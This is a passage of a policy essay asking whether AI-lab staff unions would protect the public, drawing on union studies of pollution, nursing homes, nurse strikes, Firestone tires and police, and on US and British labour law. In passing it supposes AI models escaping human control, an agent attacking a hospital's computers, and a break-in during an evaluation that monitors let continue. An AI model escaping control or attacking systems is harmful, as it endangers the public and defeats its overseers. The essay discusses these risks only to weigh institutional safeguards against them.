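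A lab could also copy the airline programs. Suppose an engineer realizes that they left a password in a file that an AI agent could read. They report the mistake to a committee of a manager, a staff representative and an outside assessor. The committee confirms that the mistake was honest, checks whether the agent used the password, and recommends changing the company's software so that agents can't read such files. The engineer keeps their job, and other teams learn to look for the same fault.

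The FAA's rules let any employee group, not just a union, supply a representative. But staff would have to trust that person, which would be difficult if management had made the choice. The committee's outside member would also be weaker than the FAA, which can penalize an airline whether or not the airline wants it on the committee. Until a regulator has similar power over AI labs, the staff's side of the committee would have to apply more of the pressure, and judging by the refineries, it could struggle to get expensive repairs made.

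## Whether unions protect people outside the workforce

A coal miners' safety committee protects the people who elected it. The worst AI accidents would mostly harm people who have no vote in any lab's union, so these unions might do little for them unless organized workers also protect outsiders such as patients, customers and neighbours.

Workers have a selfish reason to protect outsiders when one measure protects both. A mask, for example, helps stop a nursing assistant from catching a virus and from passing it on. Professional duty can also lead workers to protect outsiders. Nurses at a San Francisco hospital who voted to unionize in December 2025 wanted a say in patient care, particularly staffing, according to National Nurses United's *San Francisco RNs win historic union vote* (2026). More nurses on a ward make patients safer and each nurse's shift easier.

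The interests of workers and outsiders conflict when protecting outsiders would cost workers money, expose them to danger or threaten their jobs. Discipline is the most obvious example, because the public wants a dangerous employee removed and the union has to defend that employee.

### Toxic waste

A factory can release its toxic waste into the air, land and water, or have workers recycle it, burn it for energy or treat it. Releasing it harms the neighbours, while handling it can harm the workers. Workers also breathe the local air, so a union could reasonably push for either option.

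*Better Safe than Sorry* (Schauf and Schoonjans, 2022) compared narrow union wins with narrow losses among 605 votes at American factories. Over the next three years, the change in on-site releases was 14.7 percentage points higher where the union had won, and the change in recycling and other treatment was 59.3 points lower. *Better Safe than Sorry?* (Schoonjans, 2025) reports that air quality within five miles also got worse.

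But factories where the union won also had fewer catastrophic releases and did more to avoid producing waste. Both changes help workers as well as neighbours. The unions seem to have reduced the dangers that members shared with neighbours, and shifted some other dangers from members to neighbours.

The effects were stronger for less toxic chemicals, so the additional harm to neighbours may be smaller than one would expect from the quantities. The study also doesn't show that fewer workers got hurt. It cites the death rate among refuse and recycling collectors as evidence that handling waste is dangerous, but their work is quite different from treating chemicals in a factory. Treatment is also expensive, so some factories may have cut it to pay for higher wages, though Schauf and Schoonjans found that a shortage of money didn't explain their results.

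*The power of the people* (2024) found a similar split in companies' environmental and social scores after close union votes. Scores rose for things that mainly benefit employees and fell for things that mainly benefit outsiders. Both effects were larger where unions had more bargaining power. Researchers disagree about how much such scores mean, so the waste figures are better evidence.

### Nursing home residents

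The best-known evidence that unions protect outsiders comes from the COVID-19 pandemic. Dean and colleagues compared 355 nursing homes in New York between March and May 2020. The death rate from COVID-19 among residents was 30% lower in homes with unions, according to GW Today's *Unionized Nursing Homes Saw Fewer COVID-19 Deaths*. Protective equipment was also more common in homes with unions, by 13.8% for N95 masks and 7.3% for eye shields, according to George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes Had Fewer COVID-19 Deaths, New Study Finds*. The researchers think unions may have saved residents' lives by demanding protective equipment for staff.

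Their national study, *Resident Mortality And Worker Infection Rates From COVID-19* (2022), found a smaller difference, which SEIU's *New study shows union difference in nursing homes* puts at 10.8% fewer resident deaths. SEIU, a union that represents nursing home workers, supplied the data on which homes had unions. The researchers estimated that unions in every home could have prevented about 8,000 deaths in ten months, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Industry-wide unionization could have led to 8000 fewer nursing home resident deaths* (2022). Their estimate assumes the unions caused the difference, which a comparison between different homes can't establish.

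Olson, Rajgopal and Bai (2022), in *Comparison of resident COVID-19 mortality between unionized and nonunionized private nursing homes*, found no significant difference. They object that Dean's data count a home as unionized even if its only union member is a janitor and it has no union contract. They counted a home as unionized only if it had filed a notice of contract bargaining between 2015 and 2019. By April 2022, COVID-19 had killed a median of 10.2% of residents in unionized homes and 10.7% in the others, and they found no clear effect of unionization after adjusting for other differences between the homes.

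However, Olson and colleagues had to match the notices to homes by name, and left out matches they weren't sure of. They classified only 9% of homes as unionized, compared with 17% in Dean's data. If some of their non-union homes really had unions, union and non-union homes would look more alike than they were. The published figures also imply a wide 95% interval, from about 1.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.9 points more. Dean's 10.8% reduction would be about 1.2 points, so the data are consistent with no benefit and, barely, with the one Dean found.

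In May 2026 the US Department of Labor's *Resident mortality and worker infection rates from COVID-19* rated Dean's national study as weak evidence that unions reduced infections among staff, because it didn't account for how often homes tested them. That criticism matters less for deaths. If union homes tested more, they would have found more infections, making the unions look less effective than they were.

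Before the pandemic, Sojourner, Town and colleagues (2012) used close unionization votes to study nursing homes and found that unionizing reduced staffing but didn't make care worse. If unions saved residents during the pandemic, it was probably because staff and residents could infect each other.

### Hospital patients

In *Do Unionized Registered Nurses Reduce AMI Mortality?*, Ash and Seago found that heart-attack patients were less likely to die in Californian hospitals whose nurses had a union. After they adjusted for differences between patients and hospitals, the death rate was 0.8 percentage points lower, or 5.5% below the average of 14.6%. Hospitals where nurses unionize might also have better equipment or more experienced doctors, and the adjustments may not fully account for this.

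Dube, Kaplan and Thompson (2016), in *Nurse Unions and Patient Outcomes*, studied what changed when Californian nurses voted on whether to unionize between 1996 and 2005. Hospitals where the union won did better on 12 of 13 patient outcomes that nursing might affect than hospitals where it lost. If each outcome were an independent coin toss, a result at least that good would happen by chance about once in 585 tries. But a ward that prevents one complication often prevents others, so the outcomes aren't independent and chance is a more likely explanation than that figure suggests.

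Nurses were more likely to seek a union at hospitals where care was getting worse, so simply comparing hospitals with and without unions would make unions look harmful. But a hospital that has had a few bad years may recover even without a union, which could make unions look more helpful than they are. Comparing only hospitals that held a vote reduces both problems, though nurses who won the vote may have worked in better-run hospitals than nurses who lost.

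In an earlier working paper, Dube and colleagues reported that the biggest improvements, including fewer cases of lung failure, were between 15% and 60% of the average rate. The largest changes came in the year of the vote, which the researchers take as evidence that the union caused the improvement. But an improvement that year is surprisingly fast, since many new unions take more than a year to win a contract. Managers might have responded to the vote itself, or nurses might have felt freer to challenge a doctor's mistake. The figures also come from discharge records, so changes in what hospitals wrote down could explain some of the improvement.

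### Nurses' strikes

A union that improves care in most years can still harm patients when it strikes. Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, found that patients admitted to New York hospitals during nurses' strikes were 18.3% more likely to die in hospital and 5.7% more likely to be readmitted within 30 days. They compared these patients with those admitted to the same hospitals at other times and with patients at other hospitals in the region.

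Hospitals admitted fewer patients during strikes, but those patients were similar in age and illness to patients admitted at other times, so the higher death rate probably wasn't caused by healthier patients staying away. An earlier version of the study (Gruber and Kleiner 2010) also looked at 13 strikes in which hospitals hired replacement nurses. Admissions hardly fell in those strikes, but the death rate rose by about as much as in the others. The study counted only deaths in hospital within ten days of admission, so some of the patients who died during strikes might have died soon afterwards anyway.

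The 2010 version covers 50 strikes and estimates that they caused 138 deaths among 38,228 patients, or about 2.8 deaths per strike. If a nurses' union lowers the death rate for heart attacks by 0.8 percentage points, it would prevent that many deaths for every 345 heart-attack patients its hospital treated. A union that rarely strikes could then save more patients than it harms. This assumes that unions caused the lower death rate Ash and Seago found, and the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that strikes kill.

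Most of these strikes were over wages, and some were over the number of nurses per patient. Patients admitted during a strike faced the risk in both cases.

### Firestone's tires

A labour dispute at the tire maker Bridgestone/Firestone in the 1990s may have led to the deaths of some of the company's customers. In early 1994 the company demanded 12-hour shifts that rotated between day and night, and 30% lower pay for new workers. About 4,200 workers at several plants went on strike that July, and the company hired replacements. The union offered to return in May 1995, but the two sides didn't agree on a contract until December 1996.

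In August 2000 the company recalled 14.4 million tires, mostly fitted to Ford Explorers, because the tread could suddenly come off. Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared tires made at the Decatur, Illinois, plant during the dispute with tires made there in other years and tires from two other plants. After adjustment, the Decatur tires made during the dispute led to about 4.4 times as many claims for injuries or damage as they otherwise would have. Krueger and Mas estimate that the additional defects killed more than 40 people.

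Inexperienced replacements don't seem to have been the main problem. Complaints were relatively rare for tires made early in the strike and in early 1995, when many replacements were working. They were most common for tires made in the months around the company's demands, and in late 1995 and early 1996, when returning strikers worked beside their replacements.

According to Quality Magazine's *Firestone revisited*, Firestone accepted that manufacturing at Decatur had contributed to the failures but denied that the dispute had. Firestone also blamed the design of the Explorer and the low tire pressure that Ford recommended. But neither can explain why tires made at Decatur during the dispute also failed sooner in Firestone's own laboratory tests, which used the same pressure, load and temperature for every tire. Something else that changed at the plant in 1994 and changed back after 1996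 might explain it. Krueger and Mas know of no such change, but they warn against generalizing from one company that attracted attention because its tires failed.

The evidence also concerns bitter conflict more than unions. A third plant, in Canada, had a union and a six-month strike, but it used no replacement workers and saw no similar rise in claims.

The union's response to the recall was more worrying. Its members were again working without a contract, and about 1,800 of them worked at Decatur. A local union officer, Harland Smith, said the plant's workers were "as qualified and safety-conscious as any worker in the world", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illinois Firestone Plant Torn by Labor Tension, Tire Recall*. The socialist website WSWS's *Firestone recalls millions of tires in US following accident reports* (2000) reports that the local's publicity chairman denied that the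 plant's tires had any quality problems.

But one veteran worker, who wouldn't give his name, told the Los Angeles Times that after the strike he wouldn't have let his son buy Firestone tires. Others reportedly testified that they had followed orders to pierce blisters in the tires' sidewalls with a sharp tool. Krueger and Mas quote one of them as saying, "I protested it, but I done it."

The union officials may have believed what they said. The company hadn't shown workers the data behind the recall, and one picketing worker pointed out that the workers' own families used Firestone tires. But union members' jobs depended on the plant's reputation, and the company closed the plant in December 2001. Officials in that position are poor judges of whether a product is safe, and a worker who publicly disagreed with them would have had to blame colleagues as well as the company.

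### Product recalls

Firestone might be an unusual case, but *Labor Unions and Product Quality Failures* (Kini, Shen and colleagues, 2022) found more product recalls at unionized companies across many industries. Recalls were also more frequent after a union narrowly won a vote than after it narrowly lost. The paper suggests that unions raise costs and leave companies less money to invest in quality. *Labor Unions Reduce Product Quality* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggests instead that unions stop companies from disciplining careless workers.

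The result is harder to interpret because a recall is also how a company deals with a dangerous product. If union members report more defects, recalls could rise for the same reason that injury records rose in coal mines, even though fewer dangerous products would stay on the market. Regulators order some recalls, which limits this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Police officers

A union's job conflicts most with accountability when a member has hurt someone. Most sheriffs' deputies in Florida had no right to bargain collectively until a state supreme court ruling gave it to them in January 2003. The state's city police already had that right. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (Dharmapala, McAdams and Rappaport, 2018) estimates the ruling's effect on violent misconduct, such as assault and excessive force, by comparing deputies with city police. Because a court made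 the change, the results don't depend on which deputies chose to organize.

Violent incidents at the 58 sheriffs' offices in the study rose from an average of 0.51 a year before the ruling to 0.62 after it. At city police departments, they fell from 0.24 to about 0.20. If the sheriffs' offices had seen the same proportional fall, they would have averaged about 0.42 incidents, so the actual figure was about 46% higher. After adjusting for other differences, Dharmapala and colleagues estimate an increase of about 40%. At a typical office with 210 officers, that means one more violent incident every five years.

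These are mostly incidents that an officer's own agency had investigated and upheld. A unionized office might handle complaints more formally and so record more of them. Dharmapala and colleagues reply that incidents also seem to have risen at offices that never signed a union contract, where more formal handling is less likely. But that rise was smaller and only borderline significant. The records could also understate the rise in violence if union protections made complaints harder to uphold.

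Dharmapala and colleagues also discuss a study by Goncalves that compared Florida agencies where officers voted for a union with those where they voted against one. Goncalves found only a small, statistically insignificant effect on misconduct. The claim that bargaining rights increase violence is therefore plausible but unsettled.

In the version published in 2022, Dharmapala and colleagues found that the result held for officers hired before the ruling, so new recruits didn't cause the increase. The researchers think existing officers feared punishment less. Many police contracts make it harder to investigate and discipline officers, and arbitrators in Chicago frequently overturned disciplinary orders. In one Oakland case, the city paid $650,000 to settle a claim and fired the officer involved, but an arbitrator reinstated him with back pay, according to the libertarian outlet Mises Wire.

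Reinstatement with back pay is also what an arbitrator could offer an engineer whom a lab had fired for reporting a safety problem.

### Where AI staff would stand

AI staff would share some interests with the public and not others, depending on the decision.

| Decision at a lab | What staff have at stake | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying a model that might escape human control | Their own lives, but also the value of their stock | Masks in nursing homes |
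| Adding slow, tedious checks that mainly protect users | More work for little personal benefit | Treating toxic waste |
| Admitting that a released model is dangerous | Their jobs, stock and reputation | Firestone's tires |
| Dismissing someone who ignored a warning | The job security of every member | Police discipline |

The first row is the best reason to expect AI staff to protect outsiders, because a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too. But this selfish reason weakens quickly as the disaster gets smaller. The hypothetical employee with several million dollars in stock would lose $78,000 from a month's delay, and would pay $100,000 to lower their own chance of dying by one percentage point. Suppose the delay would certainly prevent a disaster that killed one in 10,000 people worldwide, or about 800,000 people. If the employee was as likely to die as anyone else, preventing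 it would be worth only $1,000 to them.

Staff who accept a delay to prevent that disaster would have to do so mainly because they care about other people. Many of them probably do care, but nurses have more reminders of the people they could harm, because they meet their patients and can lose their licences for harming them, whatever their union contract says. Most AI engineers never meet the people their models might harm, and they don't need a licence. Licensing isn't a complete safeguard, though, since Florida can also take action against an officer's certification.

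The effects of a strike would also depend on who walked out. A strike by the people training a new model would delay its release, but if the people monitoring AI agents walked out while the agents kept running, a break-in might go unnoticed. American health care unions have to give ten days' notice before a strike. Lab staff could promise similar notice and agree with the company to keep monitoring the agents unless it shut them down.

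### Protecting the careless engineer

A just cause clause would protect both an honest employee who reported a fault and a careless one who caused it. The arbitrator is supposed to tell them apart, but may find this difficult. Before the Hugging Face break-in, on-call staff at OpenAI looked into an alert and let the evaluation continue. That decision could have been a reasonable mistake or serious negligence, and an outsider would need a lot of technical evidence to decide which. If the employee who reported the decision and the one who made it belonged to the same union, the union might have to defend both.

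Whether the job-protection clause makes a lab safer depends partly on how many of the reported faults the company fixes. Suppose the clause leads staff to report 30 more faults a year but also makes them slightly less careful, so that they cause five more. If the company fixes 10% of the additional faults reported, it fixes three, and the lab ends up with two more faults than before. If it fixes 40%, it fixes 12, and the lab ends up with seven fewer. With these numbers, the clause helps only if the company fixes more than about 17% of the additional faults reported. If the company fixes too few, the clause could leave the public worse off.

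Narrower protection would reduce this problem. SB 53 protects people who report danger but doesn't make it harder to dismiss them for causing it. The airline programs protect people who report their own honest mistakes, but not reckless or deliberate violations. A union contract could make the same distinction, though employees would have to trust whoever decided what counted as reckless.

The public could also have a say in that decision. According to Jotwell, the legal scholar Stephen Rushin found that cities and police unions usually negotiate disciplinary protections out of public view. He also proposes more public oversight and a larger role for democratic officials in disciplinary appeals. A lab and its union could publish their rules on safety lapses and let an outside assessor sit on the appeals panel. Union members might reject this because it could make them easier to dismiss.

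## What labour law lets AI staff organize and bargain over

A union can write rules about safety lapses into a contract only if the company agrees to them, and the law requires companies to discuss some subjects but not others. It also determines who can belong to the group a union bargains for and what happens to employees who stop work.

Staff at an AI lab might want it to delay releasing a new model until the model passes a test for attempts to escape human control. In the United States, where most frontier labs are based, the law would protect them fairly well if they complained about their own treatment, but less well if they went on strike over the release. They would probably have no right to make the company negotiate about the release. British law gives unions a narrower list of subjects to bargain over but protects strikers better.

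### Acting together without a union

The main American law is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 gives most private-sector employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union, and employers may not punish them for it. Lawyers call this protected concerted activity.

In the classic case, *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the furnace at a Baltimore machine shop broke down on a January day in 1959 when the temperature outside fell to 11°F. Seven of the eight machinists went home, and the company fired them for leaving without permission. They had no union and had made no specific demand, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to reinstate them with back pay. It didn't matter that the company was already repairing the furnace, because employees can keep their protection even if a walkout is unwise.

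That would help AI staff, because they wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. But their dispute would still have to be about the terms or conditions of their employment. Those clearly include having to work in a freezing workshop, but they might not include whether a model has been tested.

The Act also protects employees who share information about their working conditions. In May, the NLRB (2026), which enforces the Act, reported that a federal appeals court had ruled against an employer who fired an employee who had created a spreadsheet for sharing salaries. Sharing a spreadsheet of failed safety tests would be harder to defend, because it concerns a product and probably contains confidential information. A list of employees whose managers had told them to skip a test, or punished them for objecting, would be closer to the salary case.

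### Public campaigns and disloyalty

Employees can also campaign outside the company. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), a Texas paper company had stopped workers from distributing a union newsletter on its property. The newsletter opposed adding a right-to-work law to the state constitution and criticized the president for vetoing a higher minimum wage. The company argued that it controlled neither matter, and its workers already earned more than the minimum. The Court protected the newsletter because employees can try to improve their position through legislators, government agencies and courts as well as through their employer. They can also support employees of other companies.

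But the Court accepted that some causes are too remote from employees' interests *as employees*. The Act might not protect employees who write to Congress asking it to require escape tests on the grounds that an escaped model could kill people. They would have a better claim if they also asked Congress to protect staff who refused to skip the tests.

How staff criticize their company also affects whether the law protects them. In the Jefferson Standard case (1953), television technicians in a contract dispute handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programs but didn't mention the dispute. The Supreme Court let the company fire them for disloyalty. In 2017 a federal appeals court went further in a case about posters by Jimmy John's sandwich workers. The posters suggested that customers might be eating food made by sick employees. They also mentioned the workers' demand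 for paid sick leave, but the court still found them too disloyal to protect.

Lab staff who wrote "this model is unsafe, don't use it" would therefore be taking a serious risk. They would be safer writing that managers were making them skip tests and that they wanted this to stop, provided it was true. The first kind of warning would help the public most, but labour law protects it least. Whistleblower laws protect some of these warnings, but mainly when staff report to officials.

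### Team leads and senior researchers

The Act excludes supervisors, so a company can generally fire them for organizing. A supervisor is someone with authority to take at least one of twelve actions, such as hiring, dismissing, disciplining, promoting or assigning other employees, or to effectively recommend one. This authority counts only if they exercise it in the employer's interest and with independent judgment.

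Whether a "team lead" is a supervisor depends on what they do, not on their title. A lead who recommends whom to hire and how large their bonuses should be is probably a supervisor if the company nearly always agrees. A lead who plans experiments and reviews code while someone else decides the team's pay and promotions might not be, although that could change if the company held them responsible for their colleagues' mistakes. The employer has to prove that someone is a supervisor, which favors staff in doubtful cases.

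The courts also exclude managers, meaning people who make or carry out company policy, even if nobody reports to them. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively decided what the university taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. But the Court distinguished the professors from engineers the labour board had treated as ordinary employees even though they led project teams. Most AI researchers seem more like those engineers than like the professors.

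A committee of senior researchers that decided whether a model was ready for release would look more like the professors. The more control union members won over releases, the easier it would be for the company to argue that they were managers. The exclusions also leave out some of the most influential staff. If senior staff are the most worried about AI, as Samuel Marks of Anthropic believes, a union could lose many of its natural supporters.

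### Which subjects a company must discuss

Once a majority of employees in a suitable group chooses a union, the company has to bargain in good faith over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment", which are called mandatory subjects. Either side can raise other lawful subjects, but neither can refuse to sign a contract because the other won't agree to them. The company doesn't have to agree to the union's proposals on mandatory subjects either. If good-faith bargaining reaches a deadlock, it can usually impose its final offer.

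First National Maintenance (1981) is the most important case for the model release. The company ended its contract to clean and maintain a nursing home over a fee dispute and dismissed about 35 workers. Their union wanted to bargain over the decision, but the Supreme Court ruled that the company had to bargain only over its effects, such as severance pay. The Court asked whether the benefits of bargaining over a business decision that affects jobs would outweigh the burden on the business. It thought decisions about advertising, financing and "product type and design" had only an indirect effect on employment.

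When to release an AI model looks like a product decision. If workers couldn't make their employer bargain over a decision that eliminated their jobs, AI staff would struggle to make a lab bargain over a release date that worried them. The lab would still have to discuss the effects on staff, such as overtime before the release and night shifts for the people monitoring the model afterwards.

### Can danger to the public be a working condition?

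On a narrow reading, the Act protects people only in their role as employees. In Waters of Orchard Park (2004), two nurses had called a state hotline because a nursing home was too hot for its residents. The labour board ruled that the Act didn't protect the call because the nurses were concerned about the residents, not their own conditions. The machinists were protected because they were cold themselves. On this reading, an escaped model that endangers everyone isn't a working condition for AI researchers, just as climate change isn't one for oil workers.

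A broader reading focuses on the work employees have to do. Nurses' unions, for example, can bargain over staffing because it affects their members' workload as well as patients. In 1980 a federal appeals court protected a hospital nurse who had helped criticize conditions to an accreditation body, partly because understaffing affected employees as well as patients. AI staff could similarly argue that a rushed release changes their duties, for instance by requiring an engineer to approve a test they consider inadequate. Staff would also have to respond if a model escaped, including in the middle of the night.

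The narrow reading would probably apply if staff demand control over the release. The broader one has a good chance of applying if they ask for enough time to finish their tests, or for a rule that nobody has to approve a result they believe is false. Those demands concern workload, duties and discipline, which are ordinary subjects of bargaining. A right to refuse all work on the release is harder to classify because it concerns an individual's duties but would stop the release if enough people used it.

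The risk that the model could kill the researchers too does little to make the model's safety a working condition, because everyone else faces the same risk. Danger from a robot or a biological experiment in their own laboratory would be much easier to call a working condition.

### Stopping work

Section 502 of America's 1947 Labor Management Relations Act lets employees stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their workplace. The law doesn't count this as a strike, so they can do it even if their contract forbids strikes. The Supreme Court ruled in 1974, in a coal mining case, that they need objective evidence of the danger. The section does not cover the possibility that a model will attack computers elsewhere, because the danger must be where the employees work.

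If the law protected staff who walked out over the release at all, it would more likely treat them as ordinary strikers. Under the Mackay Radio case (1938), companies can permanently replace such strikers but can't fire them. If 100 employees strike and the company permanently fills 60 of their jobs, only 40 can return when the strike ends, and the other 60 have to wait for openings. If a lab used AI agents during a strike and then abolished some jobs for genuine business reasons, there might be no openings.

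Strikers have stronger job protection when their employer's illegal conduct at least partly caused the strike. If the lab threatened employees for organizing and they struck in response, all 100 could normally return to their jobs, even if the lab had to dismiss their replacements. But they might wait many months for the board to decide whether the threats had helped cause the strike.

The secretive "research strikes" that some DeepMind staff have considered would be risky in the United States. The board doesn't usually protect people who deliberately slow down or refuse part of their job while staying at work and collecting their pay. A recognized union would also risk breaking its duty to bargain if it struck to win a demand on a subject that the company didn't have to discuss.

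### The labour board in late 2026

Many of these rules depend on the National Labor Relations Board, whose majority usually changes with the presidency. The board has five seats and needs three members to decide cases. It lost that quorum in 2025 when President Trump fired a Democratic member, leaving hundreds of cases undecided for nearly a year, according to Wiessner's *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Sixth Circuit Rules Against NLRB's Cemex Decision* (2026) reports that two new Republican members restored the quorum on January 7, 2026.

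By tradition, the board overrules a precedent only with three members' votes. In August the Senate confirmed a third Republican, James Macy, and reconfirmed the only Democrat for a second term. Later that month the board's general counsel, Crystal Carey (2026), in *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities*, listed the precedents she wanted the board to reconsider. The ones most relevant to lab staff follow.

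| Current precedent | What it does | Why it matters at a lab |
|---|---|---|
| McLaren Macomb | Restricts broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in severance agreements | Departing staff could find it harder to criticize the company |
| Stericycle | Makes it easier to challenge workplace rules that discourage organizing | Broad secrecy rules would be easier to defend |
| Cemex | Makes it easier for the board to order bargaining when an employer breaks the law during a union campaign | Illegal pressure on voters would be less risky for the company |
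| Thryv | Expands compensation to include other foreseeable financial losses | Dismissed staff might recover less |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026) points out that each precedent binds employers until the board overrules it. Carey also told regional offices to keep prosecuting cases under existing law. But the law firm expects the memorandum to influence which arguments her office pursues or concedes. This matters because employees can't take a case to the board themselves if the general counsel refuses to prosecute. Courts are also changing the law. Carey notes that one federal appeals court upheld the Cemex decision in 2026, while another, the Sixth Circuit, ruled against it.

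The NLRB's new majority has already made its first reversal of precedent, removing some of the leeway for employees who lose their temper during protected activity, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports. The September 23 decision rested mostly on procedural grounds, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026). Under the older standard, which the decision restored, an employer can generally punish such an outburst if it would have punished the same behavior outside a protest.

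Some unions now avoid asking the board for rulings. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (2026) describes how a union of residential assistants at Stanford won the right to hold an election for 436 people, then withdrew its petition the day before the vote. The union feared that Stanford's appeal would give the board a chance to overturn the bargaining rights of student workers at every private university. AI staff would take a similar risk if they asked this board to rule that a model release is a working condition, because a loss would set a bad precedent for staff at every other lab.

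Wiessner reports that companies including Amazon and SpaceX are also arguing that the board's system for hearing cases is unconstitutional. The board has separately handed one SpaceX case to a different federal labour agency. Employees still have their rights under the statute, but these developments could make those rights slower and harder to enforce.

### Winning recognition in Britain

In Britain, a union first asks the employer to recognize it. If the employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), a public body that can order recognition at employers with at least 21 workers. Normally, at least 10% of the workers the union wants to represent must be members, though the Employment Rights Act 2025 lets ministers lower that figure to as little as 2%. The Act also removed the requirement to show, before a ballot, that a majority would probably support recognition.

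The CAC has to agree that the proposed group is suitable for bargaining, and usually orders a ballot. A union used to need a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole group, but now it needs only a majority of the votes cast. Steinhorn reports that about 1,200 employees at Google DeepMind's London office will be able to vote. The unions would have needed at least 480 votes in favor under the old rule, but now 251 will be enough if 500 people vote.

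Unlike American law, British law has no general exclusion for supervisors. A team lead can belong to the group a union bargains for if that is compatible with effective management, so a British union might keep some senior researchers that an American one would lose.

The statutory procedure would still cover only pay, hours and holidays, unless the union and the company agree otherwise. If they can't agree how to negotiate, the CAC can impose a legally binding method. The company must then meet the union and discuss those subjects, but it doesn't have to accept any proposal.

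### Can DeepMind refuse to discuss its projects?

DeepMind's position follows this list closely. When it declined to recognize the unions in May 2026, a spokesperson said their request was to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). Steinhorn reports that the company now argues that staff can't use bargaining to decide which contracts and technologies they work on.

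The organizers want a right to refuse such work on ethical grounds. Their best legal answer is that the statute's list is a minimum, because the statute explicitly lets an employer and a union agree to negotiate over other matters. A right to refuse also concerns what an individual employee has to do, so it fits more naturally in an employment contract than a ban on military sales would.

Both sides can be right, because DeepMind may agree to discuss projects but the CAC can't make it do so. The same is true of the escape test. The table compares four versions of the escape-test demand, assuming the staff have a recognized union and, in Britain, that the company hasn't agreed to a longer list of bargaining topics.

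| What staff ask for | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| No release until the model passes | The company can probably refuse to bargain | The company can refuse to bargain |
| No employee has to work on the release until the model passes | Unclear | The company can refuse to bargain |
| No discipline for reporting a failed test | The company must bargain | The company can refuse to bargain |
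| Overtime pay for running additional tests | The company must bargain | The company must bargain |

The third row shows a serious weakness in British law for anyone who mainly wants safer reporting. This weakness matters less than it seems because British employees already have some protection against unfair dismissal. They can also take a union official to a disciplinary hearing, even if the company doesn't recognize the union.

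### Strikes and imminent danger in Britain

British unions can lawfully strike over employment matters beyond pay, hours and holidays, such as working conditions, discipline or the allocation of work. The dispute must be mainly about employment matters, and the union must hold a ballot and give the employer notice. Lawful strikers are better protected in Britain than in the United States, because since February 2026 dismissing someone for taking part in a lawful strike has been automatically unfair, however long the strike lasts.

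It is doubtful whether a strike over a model release would qualify. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal blocked the action because the dispute wasn't about employment. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that the court might have decided differently if the union had first asked for a contract term exempting its members from taking part in such broadcasts.

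That is close to what the DeepMind organizers want. But a judge in a later House of Lords case warned that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into an employment dispute just by demanding a new contract term. A union would have a reasonable case if it sincerely wanted to protect employees who refused to release an untested model, and a weaker one if it used the same wording to control the company's release schedule. In practice, it might be hard to tell which of these a union was trying to do.

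British law also protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from danger they reasonably believe is serious and imminent, and it doesn't require a ballot. In a 1999 case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal decided that "other persons" includes members of the public. An engineer who shut down an AI agent while it was attacking a hospital's computers might therefore have protection that section 502 wouldn't give in the United States. Staff who feared that next year's model could escape would find it much harder to argue that the danger was imminent.

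### Union access and safety inspections

Unions have had a legal right of access to British workplaces since October 30, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that employers who keep refusing access can be fined up to £500,000. Three days after the right took effect, Google announced an agreement with Prospect, a union that represents many technical professionals. Prospect can speak to Google's British staff in person and online, and hold sessions in the company's offices about joining a union. Google has more than 7,000 employees in Britain. Meta signed a similar agreement with Prospect in September, covering about 5,000 employees.

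An access agreement falls far short of union recognition. Google said it had made the agreement to comply with the new law and wanted to preserve "direct dialogue" with staff (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Prospect hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The DeepMind organizers are working with two other unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite, so Prospect's agreement doesn't give them a contract or bargaining rights.

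Recognition would also let a union appoint staff as safety representatives, which could matter for safety. Under regulations from 1977, these representatives can investigate hazards and complaints, normally inspect the workplace every three months, and inspect it again after certain accidents or when conditions change substantially. They can also see documents that health and safety law requires the employer to keep. If two representatives ask in writing, the employer must set up a safety committee.

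These rights are designed to protect employees' health and safety at work. A representative could inspect a laboratory where an AI system controlled robots, or investigate whether night shifts were exhausting the people who monitored agents. The representative would have no clear right to see the results of an escape test. British employers also have a legal duty not to endanger the public through their work, but government inspectors enforce that duty, not the union's safety representatives.

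A lab could extend the representatives' role by agreement. For example, it could let them see which tests a model had failed, provided they kept technical details secret. They would need training to interpret the results, but that may be easier for AI researchers than for most workplace representatives.

### What a lab could agree to voluntarily

A lab can agree to contract terms on almost any subject that the law doesn't oblige it to discuss. Staff could ask it not to release a frontier model until an outside assessor confirmed that the model had passed the tests in the company's published safety framework. If the two sides disagreed about a result, an arbitrator with technical expertise could decide within a week. The clause would barely constrain the company if it already meant to run those tests and respect the results. A company that refused might have a good reason, such as wanting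 to change an outdated test quickly, but staff could reasonably ask how committed it was to its framework.

A contract could also cover people American law leaves out. A company may choose to bargain over supervisors' terms of employment, and it could promise not to punish team leads who join a safety campaign. The contract could let strikers' stock keep vesting, or allow employees to refuse work on a release without losing pay or promotion.

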